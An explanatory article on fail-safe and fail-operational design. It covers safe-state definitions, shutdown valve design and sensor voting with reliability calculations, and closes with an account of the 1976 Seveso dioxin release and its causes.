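# When stopping is not the safe state: fail-safe and fail-operational design

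## What a safe state is, and the names for ways of failing

Fail-safe design is the part of safety engineering that deals with what happens after something breaks. Parts wear out, wires come loose and power supplies drop even with good maintenance, so designers decide in advance which condition the equipment should end up in, very often a standstill. A lawnmower blade stops when the user lets go of the handle, and an old-fashioned railway signal arm returns to "danger" when its cable snaps. For machines that do harm by stopping, engineers use fail-operational design, which aims to keep the function going after a fault.

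When the electricity fails at a gas-fired industrial furnace, a spring pushes the fuel valve shut, the flame goes out and the furnace cools. Engineers call this de-energize-to-trip, because the loss of power itself causes the protective action. The owner loses some production. But if all the flight control computers on an airliner stop in cruise, the surfaces on its wings and tail no longer follow the pilots' commands, and the aircraft has no "off" state in which it could wait in mid-air for repair. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, a survey of how different engineering traditions treat dangerous computer failures, calls aircraft flight control the "quintessential example" of a system with no safe alternative to normal service.

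### The safe state belongs to the process

A safe state is a condition of the controlled process in which risk is acceptably low and can stay low. The process is whatever the controller acts on, such as a furnace, an aircraft in flight, or a reaction in a vessel. Switching off the controller does not necessarily put the process in a safe state. If a burner's control computer switches itself off while the flame is out and the fuel valve is open, the furnace continues to fill with gas.

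*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who holds that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer system. Most of the car-industry definitions collected in the paper instead apply the term to the component under study. ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard, defines a safe state as an "operating mode" and lists "system off" as an example of an operating mode, but a car can still be heading off the road when its steering motor is off.

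IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for protective systems in refineries and chemical plants, defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved" (IEC, 2003). The second edition, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2016), still uses the phrase "safe state of the process". A note under the 2003 definition adds that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on its way from a hazard to the final one, and that in some situations a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the process, for a short time or indefinitely. So a safe state need not be a state of rest. For example, a tank of chemicals that needs a pump to keep it cool is safe only while the pump runs.

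Whether a state is safe also depends on the situation. An aircraft at the gate is in a safe state with every computer off. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives a standstill as the typical safe state for a large spinning motor, "unless it's a flying airplane".

### Six names

A *fail-safe* system goes to a safe state on a stated kind of failure. On a heavy truck, air pressure holds the brakes off against springs, so when a brake line splits, the springs push the brakes on and the truck stops. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compiled the glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) because nuclear engineers were using such terms inconsistently or without definitions. Its entry for fail-safe gives the term a meaning only for a given failure in a given situation, since a system can be safe against one failure and vulnerable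 to another. The truck's brakes are fail-safe against a split air line but not against worn linings, and if the line splits on a level crossing, the truck stops in front of a train. The IAEA also requires that the failure lead directly to safety, so the term does not apply where a standby system has to start up first.

Software can have the same property. Rushby takes an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a program checks a nuclear reactor's measurements one by one and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations are out of limits. The naive version starts with every measurement marked as normal, so if the program stalls halfway, it can leave a dangerous reading unexamined. The better version starts with every measurement marked as out of limits and clears each one only after checking it. If that program stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily (a "spurious trip"),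 which makes the plant less reliable but not unsafe.

A *fail-secure* device still protects against intruders when it fails. For example, a fail-secure electric lock stays bolted during a power cut. This can trap people inside during a fire, so locks on escape routes usually release when the power goes out.

A *fail-silent* component gives no output rather than a wrong one, like a kitchen scale whose display goes blank when the battery is low instead of showing a wrong weight. Silence is harder to interpret in a device that is normally silent, which is why smoke alarms chirp as their batteries run down.

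*Fail-passive* describes a function that disconnects on failure without disturbing what it was controlling, so that something else can take over. A car's cruise control does this when it disconnects and leaves the driver to hold the speed. The requirements are stricter for automatic landing. *CS AWO.B.CATIII.122 Fail-passive automatic landing system* (2022), a rule of the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), allows the system to lose automatic control below decision height (the height at which the crew must commit to landing or climb away) no more than once in a thousand approaches. The system must also detect and neutralise any failure that is not extremely remote before the failure significantly affects the aircraft's trim, flight path or attitude. *Fail-passive Automatic Landing System*, a pilots' forum post that reproduces regulatory wording, describes one typical arrangement,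 a pair of autopilots with automatic comparison. When the two disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which, so the reasonable response is to disconnect and give the pilot control.

A *fail-soft* system continues with reduced performance. This is also called fail-degraded operation or graceful degradation. An example is a car's limp-home mode, in which a faulty engine still runs well enough to finish the trip at low speed.

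A *fail-operational* system still performs its function after a stated number of faults. A laptop unplugged from the mains keeps working on its battery, but it stops once the battery is flat too. The term should be given with that number, and engineers often list the required response to each successive fault. Rushby explains "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" as a requirement that the system stay fully operational through two failures and reach a safe state on the third. That safe state might be an aircraft's control surface locking in its neutral position once its control signals no longer have a clear majority. Landing systems have a shorter series. According to Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition*, a system that suffers a failure below alert height, where the crew no longer breaks off the landing for a first fault, can still complete the approach, flare and landing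 automatically. After the failure, it operates as a fail-passive system.

### A silent motor in a car that still steers

Several of these names can apply to one machine at once, because its parts and the whole fail differently. Stolte and colleagues analyze a car with steer-by-wire, in which electronics alone set the angle of the front wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, push the same steering rack, and their torques add up. If motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism forces its torque to zero.

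Motor A has now stopped producing torque, so it is fail-silent. This is much better than a motor that keeps pushing to the left, because B can steer without working against it. If B alone can supply the full range of torque the car needs, the steering works as before and the system is fail-operational. If B covers only part of the range, but enough to drive safely, the system is fail-degraded. Losing A is harmless only because B has spare capacity, which engineers call redundancy. In a car with one motor, the same fault and response would leave the driver with no steering.

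### Conflicting definitions, and a taxonomy

Not everyone uses these terms in the same way. Stolte and colleagues cite about twenty publications on automated vehicles that use terms such as fail-operational without defining them, and about twenty more in the car industry whose definitions disagree. Some writers call a vehicle fail-operational if enough of it keeps working after a failure to reach a defined state, where it ends its trip. Others expect it to carry on as if nothing had happened. An automated car that pulls over on its backup brakes meets the first definition but not the second. Kopetz requires only "a minimal level of service", which others would call fail-degraded.

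Sources also disagree about what "fail-safe" means. Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who write on engineering safety, use "safe fail" for a system that behaves safely after a failure and "fail-safe" for one "designed not to fail", citing the IAEA glossary. Lecture slides based on Burns and Wellings (2001) define a fail-safe system as one that keeps its integrity while accepting a temporary halt. The 1970–1989 edition of the dictionary of IALA, the international lighthouse authorities' association, defines "fail safe" as the property that ensures a system "will continue to provide the required service" without its remote or automatic control. This is nearly the opposite of the slides' definition, but it makes sense for lighthouses because the hazard is a dark lighthouse.

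Part of the disagreement comes from the two traditions that Rushby describes. Dependability engineers try to maximise the extent to which a system works well, and safety engineers try to minimise the extent to which it can fail badly. A system can be unreliable but safe, or perfectly reliable but unsafe because someone specified the wrong behaviour, so the two groups have reason to use different terms.

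Stolte and colleagues propose to settle the usage, at least for cars, with four questions that an engineer asks in order. Is a fault present? Can the system maintain a safe state? Does it still provide its specified function? Is its available performance at least nominal, meaning the level that a fault-free system should reach? The answers yield five terms.

| Term | Fault present | Safe state maintained | Function provided | Performance |
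|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | no | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | yes | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | yes | no | – |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | no | – | – |

The table is based on a value *o(f)* assigned to each fault combination *f*, which is any subset of the set *F* of all distinct faults that can occur in the system. The value is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 otherwise. A value of 0 means fail-safe and −1 means fail-unsafe. If the value is 1 and a fault is present, the system is fail-operational when its available performance *p*ₐ*(f)* is at least the nominal performance, and fail-degraded when it is lower.

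The label therefore applies to a combination of faults, not to a machine. This is a more exact form of the IAEA's restriction, and it is demanding. Ten possible faults make 1,024 combinations, including the one with no faults, and a label for the whole system is false if the designers left even one uncovered.

The scheme does not include fail-silent. The literature does not separate it sharply from fail-safe, and Stolte and colleagues find it hard to imagine a system with no output at all. When a normally active device goes quiet, its silence conveys information, and a stability control system that shuts down usually lights a warning lamp. They would call motor A fail-safe. The drawback is that a part can count as fail-safe simply because it stops acting, since they define a safe state as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk", and a system can be anything from a motor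 to a car. They accept that one must look at the surrounding systems to judge whether the part's condition is suitable. For the same reason, they do not assume that an automated vehicle's minimal risk condition, the stable stop it should reach when it cannot continue its trip, is a safe state. The remaining risk may be too high.

When they published the scheme, no one had validated it in the series development of a real vehicle, and they concede that faults in a complex system may not come in the separate, countable units that the definitions assume. It is still the clearest set of terms in this literature for distinguishing how the function behaves from how the risk changes.

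### How much time there is, and what must keep working

A safe state does not help if the system reaches it too late. Process safety time is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a consultancy's guide to the revised standard, stresses that this time depends only on the process. A faster valve, for example, does not lengthen it. The protective system has to detect the failure and complete its action early enough to allow for lag in the process, such as the time a hot vessel takes to cool.

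Suppose a vessel will burst 60 seconds after a control valve sticks. The sensor and its logic take 10 seconds to react, the shutdown valve takes another 10 to close, and the pressure keeps rising for 20 seconds after that. The pressure therefore stops rising 20 seconds before the vessel would burst. Under the definition in IEC 61511, the process safety time is 60 seconds. But IEC 61508, in the passage that Analog Devices quotes, ends the period when the action must be complete. That makes it 40 seconds, because the pressure rises for 20 seconds after the valve closes. An engineer who took 60 seconds as the deadline for closing the valve would close it 20 seconds too late. In a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis (January 2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee complained that people use the term in different ways and often wrongly, and said that the committee, then working on a new edition,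 had needed to create a new term.

The IAEA glossary defines a nuclear plant's grace period as how long a safety function holds after an accident without any action by staff. It advises against the looser phrase "walkaway safe", which might suggest that staff are free to leave.

Any design for failure then has to specify what the safe state is, how the process reaches it, and what must keep working once it is there. An IAEA appendix on safety equipment lists requirements close to the last two. To change from its normal state to its safety state, a component needs a signal to start the change, some power or force to carry it out, and the means to continue operating in the safety state. For the burner, the loss of electricity is the signal and the spring provides the force, and afterwards the valve only has to stay shut. For the airliner, the safe state is on the ground. It gets there by a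 controlled descent and a landing, so flight control has to keep working until the aircraft is down.

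## A shutdown valve on a gas line: which way to fail, and the price of false trips

On an offshore platform, gas flows from a pipeline into a pressure vessel. If a blockage downstream stops the gas from leaving, the pressure in the vessel rises until something cuts off the supply. Plants use a *safety instrumented system*, separate from the ordinary controls, to do this. Lundteigen's lecture notes, *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 2026), divide such a system into sensors, a logic solver (the computer that determines whether to act) and final elements, such as valves.

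### From the pressure sensor to the spring

A pressure transmitter on the vessel sends its reading to the logic solver as an electric current, typically between 4 and 20 milliamperes. The logic solver compares the reading with a limit, which engineers set above the pressure that triggers an alarm in the control room. While the reading is below the limit, the logic solver keeps a current flowing to a small solenoid valve, whose electromagnet holds open a passage for compressed air. The air pushes on a piston, which compresses a strong spring and keeps the large gas valve open.

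When the pressure passes the limit:

1. The logic solver switches off the current.
2. The electromagnet releases the solenoid valve, which shuts off the air supply and vents the air from behind the piston.
3. With no air pressure against it, the spring expands and pushes the gas valve shut.

When air opens the valve, it stores energy in the spring, so the valve can close without an outside supply. The valve closes when the logic solver commands it to, and also when a cable is severed, an air hose bursts or the power fails. This is de-energize-to-trip design, as on the furnace's fuel valve.

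The transmitter is harder to make fail-safe. A high-pressure trip responds to a high reading, but a transmitter that loses power gives a low one, which looks like low pressure. *Energise to trip?*, a set of slides by the British safety consultants Foord and Howard, describes two remedies. One is to have the logic solver check separately for signs of a failed transmitter, such as a current below the valid range. The other is to use a reverse-acting transmitter, whose current falls as the pressure rises, so that a lost signal looks like dangerous pressure and trips the plant. The second is technically simpler, but maintenance staff have to remember that a low current on this instrument means high pressure.

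The spring also doesn't protect against faults in the valve itself. Foord and Howard reproduce figures from a reliability handbook in which about 90% of relay failures leave the circuit open, which causes a trip in a de-energize-to-trip circuit. In the same handbook, 60% of valve failures are "passing", meaning the closed valve leaks, and 20% are sticking. A valve that has rusted open stays open when the power goes off, and the fault may go unnoticed until the next test.

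Some valves should open when they lose power, such as one that releases gas from an overfull vessel to the flare. Lundteigen (2026), in the companion chapter *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, therefore warns against classifying failures without knowing the application. A failure to close is dangerous if the safety action is to close, but safe if the action is to open. At Fukushima in 2011, valves that closed on a loss of power cut off cooling that a reactor needed.

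### Process shutdown and emergency shutdown

The valve on the vessel belongs to the *process shutdown* system, which closes valves and stops rotating machinery in one part of the plant but leaves the electricity on. The *emergency shutdown* system above it acts on the whole facility. Operators can start an emergency shutdown from push buttons around the plant, and a confirmed fire or gas leak can start one automatically. Offshore platforms commonly have three levels of emergency shutdown, which Lundteigen lists, from lowest to highest, as ESD2, ESD1 and abandonment of the platform. Each level also triggers the ones below it, and ESD2 triggers a process shutdown.

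The two systems should not depend on each other, but large valves are expensive and take up space, so the systems sometimes share one. Each system then has its own solenoid on the shared valve, arranged so that the emergency system can still close the valve if the other system's solenoid has failed.

An emergency shutdown stops the main generators, because electrical equipment can ignite leaking gas, but it also starts the emergency generator, the fire pumps and the loudspeaker alarms. In the most severe events, the system disconnects even the battery-backed supplies after a delay, which leaves the platform with no power. Firefighting and evacuation equipment must finish its work before then or have its own energy source.

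### Functions that need power to act

A spring can close a valve without power, but a fire pump needs power to carry out its protective action, which makes it an *energize-to-trip* function. This difference changes which faults are dangerous. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of a valve actuator that loses its hydraulic supply, which is a safe failure in a de-energize-to-trip design but a dangerous one in an energize-to-trip design.

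Engineers also choose energize-to-trip in places where a spring would work. In the IDC engineering newsletter *Energize to Trip* (2009), the safety specialist Dave Macdonald describes fire protection systems that flood an area with water. If a broken wire could set one off, the sudden deluge might be as hazardous as a fire. His other example is aircraft refuelling points, which have many emergency stop buttons out in the open, so frequent cable breaks would cause too many false stops.

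For some functions either design is possible. Chemical plants can stop a runaway reaction by injecting an inhibitor, and Foord and Howard draw the injection system for one reactor both ways. If the inhibitor sits under gas pressure behind a valve that springs open without power, a blackout cannot prevent the injection, but a loose wire ruins the batch. If the valve needs power to open, a loose wire doesn't ruin the batch, but it leaves the reactor unprotected until someone finds the fault.

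An energize-to-trip function therefore needs a monitored circuit and a backup supply close to the equipment, both of which the gas valve can do without. To monitor the circuit, the logic solver sends pulses too weak to set off the action and raises an alarm if they do not come through. The backup supply can be a battery or an accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure). Macdonald points out that a circuit that is off nearly all the time uses little power, so the batteries last much longer than they would in a de-energize-to-trip system.

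He thinks these measures easily overcome the two biggest drawbacks, but he would still choose de-energize-to-trip unless there was a practical obstacle or a severe cost. Foord and Howard are more cautious. They conclude that energize-to-trip can work but is inherently more complex and leaves more ways to get it wrong, and they ask whether everyone involved understands the complexity. Their caution seems justified, because line monitoring reveals a hidden fault but the function stays out of action until someone repairs it, whereas the spring-return valve has already closed. Foord and Howard also found only a paragraph or two of published advice on the choice, and Macdonald wrote in 2009 that IEC 61511 allowed energize-to-trip but gave no significant advice on it.

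### One sensor, two or three

A protective function can go wrong by failing to act when the pressure is high or by acting when it is not. Adding sensors changes both risks, and the changes can be calculated by hand.

Suppose that a sensor develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ of one in a million hours, and that technicians test it once a year, so that the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. The probability that the sensor has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. The average over the year is the *average probability of failure on demand*:

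λτ/2 = 0.00438

The sensor would miss about one real demand in 228.

With two sensors, engineers can let either of them close the valve. They call this one-out-of-two voting, or 1oo2. The protection fails only if both sensors have failed, which has probability (λ*t*)², and the average is

(λτ)²/3 = 0.0000256

or one missed demand in about 39,000. Squaring the result for a single sensor would give a divisor of 4. The correct divisor is 3 because the danger bunches towards the end of the year, when both sensors have gone longest without a test.

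In two-out-of-three voting (2oo3), the valve closes when at least two of three sensors report high pressure. Any two failed sensors disable the function. Three sensors make three possible pairs, so the result is three times as large as for 1oo2:

(λτ)² = 0.0000767

This is one missed demand in about 13,000, somewhat worse than with two sensors. The third sensor pays for itself in false trips.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, teaching slides from the same university, give the formulas. Let each sensor produce a false high reading at a rate λₛ, also one in a million hours, and let a repair take *r* = 8 hours. A single sensor trips the plant falsely at the rate λₛ, or once in 114 years. With 1oo2 voting, a false reading from either sensor is enough, so the rate doubles to 2λₛ, or once in 57 years. With 2oo3 voting, one false reading does nothing by itself.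 A second sensor has to give one while technicians are still repairing the first. Any of the three can go first (3λₛ), and the chance that one of the other two follows within the repair time is about 2λₛ*r*, which makes

6λₛ²*r*

or once in 2.4 million years.

Requiring both of two sensors to agree would also prevent most false trips, but a hidden fault in either one would disable the protection. The probability of failure on demand would be λτ, twice that of a single sensor.

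Voting also applies to valves, and the piping layout determines which kind. Two shutdown valves in series are always 1oo2, because the gas stops if either closes. They protect better than one valve but interrupt production more often.

### Failures with a shared cause

The figure of 2.4 million years is not credible because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. The three are probably the same model, exposed to the same weather, and calibrated by the same technician from the same instructions. Lundteigen gives the example of two shutdown valves that both fail to close because someone fitted both with undersized actuators.

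The usual way to allow for this is the *beta-factor model*. It splits the failure rate of each sensor into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part βλ for common-cause failures, which disable all the sensors in the group together. The common-cause part behaves like a single extra device that no amount of voting can get around, so it adds βλτ/2 to the probability of failure on demand. For 1oo2 with β at 10%, this gives

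(0.9λτ)²/3 + 0.1λτ/2 = 0.0000207 + 0.000438 = 0.000459

The common-cause term makes up 95% of the total. The same split applies to false trips. Common-cause failures add βλₛ to the 2oo3 rate but lower the 1oo2 rate slightly, to (2 − β)λₛ, because two false readings with one cause make only one trip.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand, independent faults only | With 10% common cause | Average time between false trips, independent faults only | With 10% common cause |
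|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.00438 | 0.00438 | 114 years | 114 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.0000256 | 0.000459 | 57 years | 60 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.0000767 | 0.000500 | 2.4 million years | 1,140 years |

A second sensor makes the protection less than ten times better, not 171 times better as it seemed. Adding a third or fourth hardly helps. In Lundteigen's table, which uses a β of 5%, the probability is 0.000242 for one-out-of-two (1oo2) and 0.000219 for both one-out-of-three and one-out-of-four.

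The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always takes out the whole group, although a bad calibration might affect only two of three sensors. SINTEF's method corrects β for the voting arrangement, doubling it for 2oo3 and halving it for one-out-of-three. With that correction, the value for 2oo3 is about 0.00095, roughly twice the value for 1oo2. The β for false trips may also differ from the β for dangerous faults. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

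The oil and gas industry long took its values of β mostly from expert judgement and nuclear plants. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations to see how often failures shared a cause. They suggested a β of 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for process transmitters, compared with 5% and 6% in SINTEF's 2013 handbook. For fire dampers the figure was 20%. The installations varied a great deal, and some had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment. Still, Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier calculations for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. The 10% in the table above is therefore not pessimistic. Designers can also estimate β from a checklist that gives points for measures such as separate cables and different technologies. On the checklist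 that Lundteigen adapts from the machinery standard IEC 62061, even the worst score gives a β of only 10%, less than Hauge and colleagues suggest for shutdown valves.

Common-cause failures also raise the failure probability of the whole chain from sensor to valve. Lundteigen adds up the probabilities of failure for a function with three sensors in 2oo3, one logic solver and two valves in 1oo2. Without common causes, the total is 0.000745. With a β of 5% for the sensors and 10% for the valves, it triples to 0.0022, and more than half of that comes from the two valves failing together. International standards grade protective functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with a factor of ten between levels. The first total is in the SIL 3 range and the second is in the SIL 2 range, so leaving out common causes would overrate this function by one level.

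Tests also miss some faults. A yearly test may show that a valve closes but not whether it leaks. A plant can test its valves one at a time, but it can hardly rehearse a shutdown in which they all draw on the same hydraulic supply at once. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the hidden faults in our single sensor, and only a complete test every ten years finds the rest. The formula in Ottermo and colleagues' handbook then gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.0083, nearly double the original figure.

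### Why a false trip is a safety matter

The fail-safe spring also causes false trips because it closes the valve when a wire comes loose, just as it does when pressure is high. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) calls this a side effect of fail-safe design and recommends that designers calculate the rate of false trips before they build the system.

Ottermo and colleagues estimate failure rates for single instruments, using field data from more than three billion operating hours of platform and onshore equipment at 54 facilities. For pressure transmitters, they estimate 0.58 safe failures per million hours, or one in about 200 years. A "safe" failure either sets off the protective action without need or merely keeps the equipment in its safe state. For level transmitters, which have to cope with foam and changing liquid densities, the rate is 4.2 per million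 hours, or one in 27 years. A plant with a hundred level transmitters, each able to trip something on its own, should expect three or four safe failures a year. The handbook's rates do not measure how often whole plants trip.

Self-diagnosis can add to the number of false trips. The pressure transmitters in the handbook also have 1.36 dangerous failures per million hours, and their diagnostics catch 0.88 of these. If the system is set to trip whenever it detects such a fault, a single transmitter can stop the plant 1.46 times per million hours instead of 0.58. The plant shuts down more often but is less exposed to hidden dangerous faults, which is usually a good trade.

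Other false trips happen without any fault in the instruments. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a flame detector that is triggered by reflected sunlight, and one that correctly detects a flame from welding. They also list human error and the loss of a shared utility, such as the air supply, as causes.

Standards differ on how seriously to treat false trips. IEC 61508 counts a false trip as a safe failure, because the equipment ends up in its safe state. IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate the rate of false trips and take it into account, but does not specify how. OREDA, a database in which oil companies pool their reliability records, classes false trips as critical failures, though the reason is lost production.

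Calling a closed valve "safe" ignores the restart that must follow. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list hazards during restoration among the effects of false trips, alongside stress on the equipment and lost production. Every false trip puts pipes and machines through a shutdown and restart that the plant did not need. Repeated false alarms also make operators trust the system less, and they may need that trust when a trip is genuine.

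Sometimes a false trip itself creates the hazard. An airbag that goes off on a clear road can make the driver lose control. On the platform, a valve on a separator's outlet may close for no reason while oil and gas keep flowing in. The separator then begins to fill, and another protective function has to stop the inflow. Some chemical reactions have to run to completion because interrupting them can make them run away, as happened at Seveso in 1976.

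## Seveso, 1976: a chemical batch stopped before it was finished

On Saturday 10 July 1976, a reactor at the ICMESA chemical factory in Meda, near Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin over the neighbouring town of Seveso. The workers had stopped the reactor early that morning, partway through a batch, and gone home for the weekend.

The factory made trichlorophenol, which was used to make a disinfectant for medicinal soaps. The same mixture also produces traces of TCDD, a very poisonous dioxin, and much more when it gets too hot.

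### From Friday afternoon to Saturday lunchtime

The workers began loading the reactor at four on Friday afternoon. The Italian researcher Paolo Cardillo, in *ICMESA di Seveso, la cronaca e le cause dell'incidente*, lists the charge as 2,000 kg of tetrachlorobenzene, 1,100 kg of caustic soda, 3,235 kg of ethylene glycol as a solvent, and 609 kg of xylene, which helps to carry off water. Hailwood (2016), in *Seveso*, a retrospective written 40 years after the accident, describes the rest of the process:

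1. Heat the mixture to about 150 °C until no more water forms.
2. Raise it slowly to about 170 °C to boil off the xylene.
3. Boil off glycol under vacuum.
4. Add a large excess of cold water to stop the reaction, which chemists call quenching.

The manual called for removing half of the glycol, then adding water and cooling the mixture to 50–60 °C, according to Kobayashi and Tamura's *Leakage of toxic substances at a chemical plant*, an entry in a Japanese database of industrial failures. On Saturday morning, the workers had removed only 15% of the glycol. They turned off the heating at 4:45 and the stirrer at 5:00, let the reactor return to atmospheric pressure, and left. (Hailwood puts the shutdown at 6:00.) They had not added water or cooled the mixture, which was at 158 °C.

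At 12:37 a bursting disc, a plate that gives way at a set pressure, ruptured, and the release lasted about twenty minutes. *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a case study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), confirms that the workers had interrupted the production cycle and left the batch without stirring or cooling. The factory had set the disc at 3.5 bar to guard against excess pressure from the compressed air that moved materials into the reactor. HSE notes that a lower setting would have vented the mixture at a less hazardous temperature. The vent led to the roof and had no vessel to catch the released material.

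Gustin (2001) explains in *How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents* that the workers left the mixture hot because the next stage, an acid treatment, had to wait until Monday, and the product would have crystallised if it had cooled. But the operating rules allowed a shutdown only before any glycol had distilled off, or after the workers had completed the distillation and quenched the mixture. These were the batch's safe interruption points, the stages of a task at which stopping leaves it in a known and acceptable condition.

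Kobayashi and Tamura suggest that the workers may have disregarded the instructions because these listed the steps without the reasons for them. Italian prosecutors claimed that no one had ever left the reactor in this state before, and nobody disputed it. Even so, Hailwood thinks the company could have foreseen that a batch might be stopped partway, and recommends planning production so that workers can finish safely in the time they have.

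The cloud contaminated about 1,800 hectares. Estimates of how much TCDD it contained range from about 2 kg (Gustin's paper) to as much as 30 kg (*Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins*, an assessment by the EU's food safety agency). Gustin also gives a concentration of 3,500 parts per million, which would mean about 20 kg if the whole batch escaped. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) gives six tonnes, which cannot be right because the entire batch weighed about seven tonnes.

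The first evacuation came only on 26 July, and 736 people eventually had to leave their homes. HSE reports no human deaths from TCDD, but thousands of animals died. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that about 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease. The European Union named its law on major accident hazards, the Seveso Directive, after the town.

### Heat production and heat removal

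An exothermic reaction gives off heat. It stays under control only while the reactor loses heat at least as fast as the reaction produces it, and the two respond differently to temperature. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a guide from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, gives the usual rule that a rise of 10 °C doubles or triples the rate of a reaction and therefore its heat output. The exact relationship is

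*q*(*T*) = *q*₀ · e^(−(*E*/*R*)(1/*T* − 1/*T*₀))

where *q*₀ is the heat output at a reference temperature *T*₀, *E* is the activation energy (which determines how strongly the reaction responds to temperature) and *R* is the gas constant. Temperatures here are in kelvins. Heat removal through the reactor wall grows only in proportion to the difference between the mixture and the coolant:

*q*ₒᵤₜ = *UA*(*T* − *T*c)

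Here *A* is the area of the wall, *T*c is the coolant's temperature and *U* measures how easily heat passes between the mixture and the coolant. When the stirrer stops, *U* falls sharply. The liquid next to the wall cools, but stirring no longer carries heat there from the middle.

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a reaction produces 10 kW of heat at 150 °C, and twice as much for every 10 °C rise. The coolant is at 130 °C and removes 1 kW for each degree of difference between the mixture and the coolant, or 0.25 kW without stirring.

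| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed, stirred | Heat removed, unstirred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 °C | 5 kW | 10 kW | 2.5 kW |
| 150 °C | 10 kW | 20 kW | 5 kW |
| 160 °C | 20 kW | 30 kW | 7.5 kW |
| 170 °C | 40 kW | 40 kW | 10 kW |
| 180 °C | 80 kW | 50 kW | 12.5 kW |

With the stirrer on, a mixture at 160 °C cools by itself. The point of no return is 170 °C, because above it each further degree increases heat production more than heat removal. With the stirrer off, heat production exceeds heat removal at every temperature in the table, so even a mixture at 140 °C goes into a runaway reaction, heating up until it runs out of reactants or bursts the vessel.

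A runaway reaction begins slowly. If the first 10 °C rise takes eight hours and the rate doubles with every 10 °C, the next rise takes four hours, then two, then one. Half the time to intervene has therefore gone once the temperature has risen by 10 °C. ESCIS points out that designers also have to set the alarm somewhat above the normal temperature to avoid false alarms, which uses up part of that time.

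ESCIS describes a case much like Seveso. One Friday evening, a technical problem kept workers from emptying 2,600 kg of a molten chemical out of a reactor. Laboratory tests had shown that the product would degrade by 1% a day at 90 °C, so they accepted the loss and left it unstirred over the weekend. On Sunday evening the reactor burst and its cover went through the roof. The laboratory had measured the decomposition at a constant temperature, which meant that the heat could escape, but the large, unstirred reactor retained almost all of it.

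### What first heated the mixture

At Seveso, this mechanism seems too slow to explain the accident by itself. Givaudan, ICMESA's parent company, estimated that the mixture would need five to ten days to warm itself from 160 to 180 °C, even if it lost no heat. Starting from 185–190 °C, a 20 °C rise would take seven or eight hours, close to the actual delay. Cardillo reports both estimates. One passage in Hailwood's article gives the reactor's last known temperature as 185 °C, but another gives 158 °C, as do other accounts, so the higher figure may be a mistake. Either something heated at least part of the mixture, or the tests missed a reaction.

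T. G. Theofanous proposed in 1981 that the heat came from the reactor's wall. The reactor was only about a third full, and its heating coil carried superheated steam, so the bare wall above the liquid was at about 300 °C. As Hailwood summarises the theory, once the stirrer was off, heat radiating from the wall could raise a thin layer at the liquid's surface to 220–230 °C, enough to start the violent decomposition. With the stirrer on, that heat would have spread through several tonnes of liquid. The operators intended to use steam at about 190 °C, and Kobayashi and Tamura trace the hotter steam to a turbine whose exhaust became hotter at low load.

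Later experiments made this account more plausible. Chemists had thought the mixture was stable up to about 230 °C, but the tests Cardillo describes found a weak reaction starting at 180 °C. A hot layer could therefore have started heating itself well before it reached the temperature of the violent reaction.

Gustin argues that no outside heat was needed. The glycol used as a solvent also reacts with leftover caustic soda to form sodium glycoxide. Glycoxide decomposes autocatalytically, meaning that the reaction speeds itself up as it proceeds, even at a constant temperature. It could have been active at 160 or 170 °C and accelerated hours later. Tests that heat a sample quickly would miss this delay. According to Gustin, they detect decomposition only from 230–250 °C, but a sample held at 190 °C can start to heat itself after a long wait.

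However, slow tests on the Seveso mixture also found little heating. Cardillo cites work by Givaudan's owner, Hoffmann-La Roche, in which the mixture warmed by about 2 °C in a day at 160 °C. At 180 °C the temperature rose only slightly and stopped rising after 24 hours. According to Gustin, the onset depends on how much glycoxide is present, so the laboratory mixture may have differed from the one in the reactor. Still, the hot-wall theory fits the seven-hour delay better and explains why the stirrer mattered.

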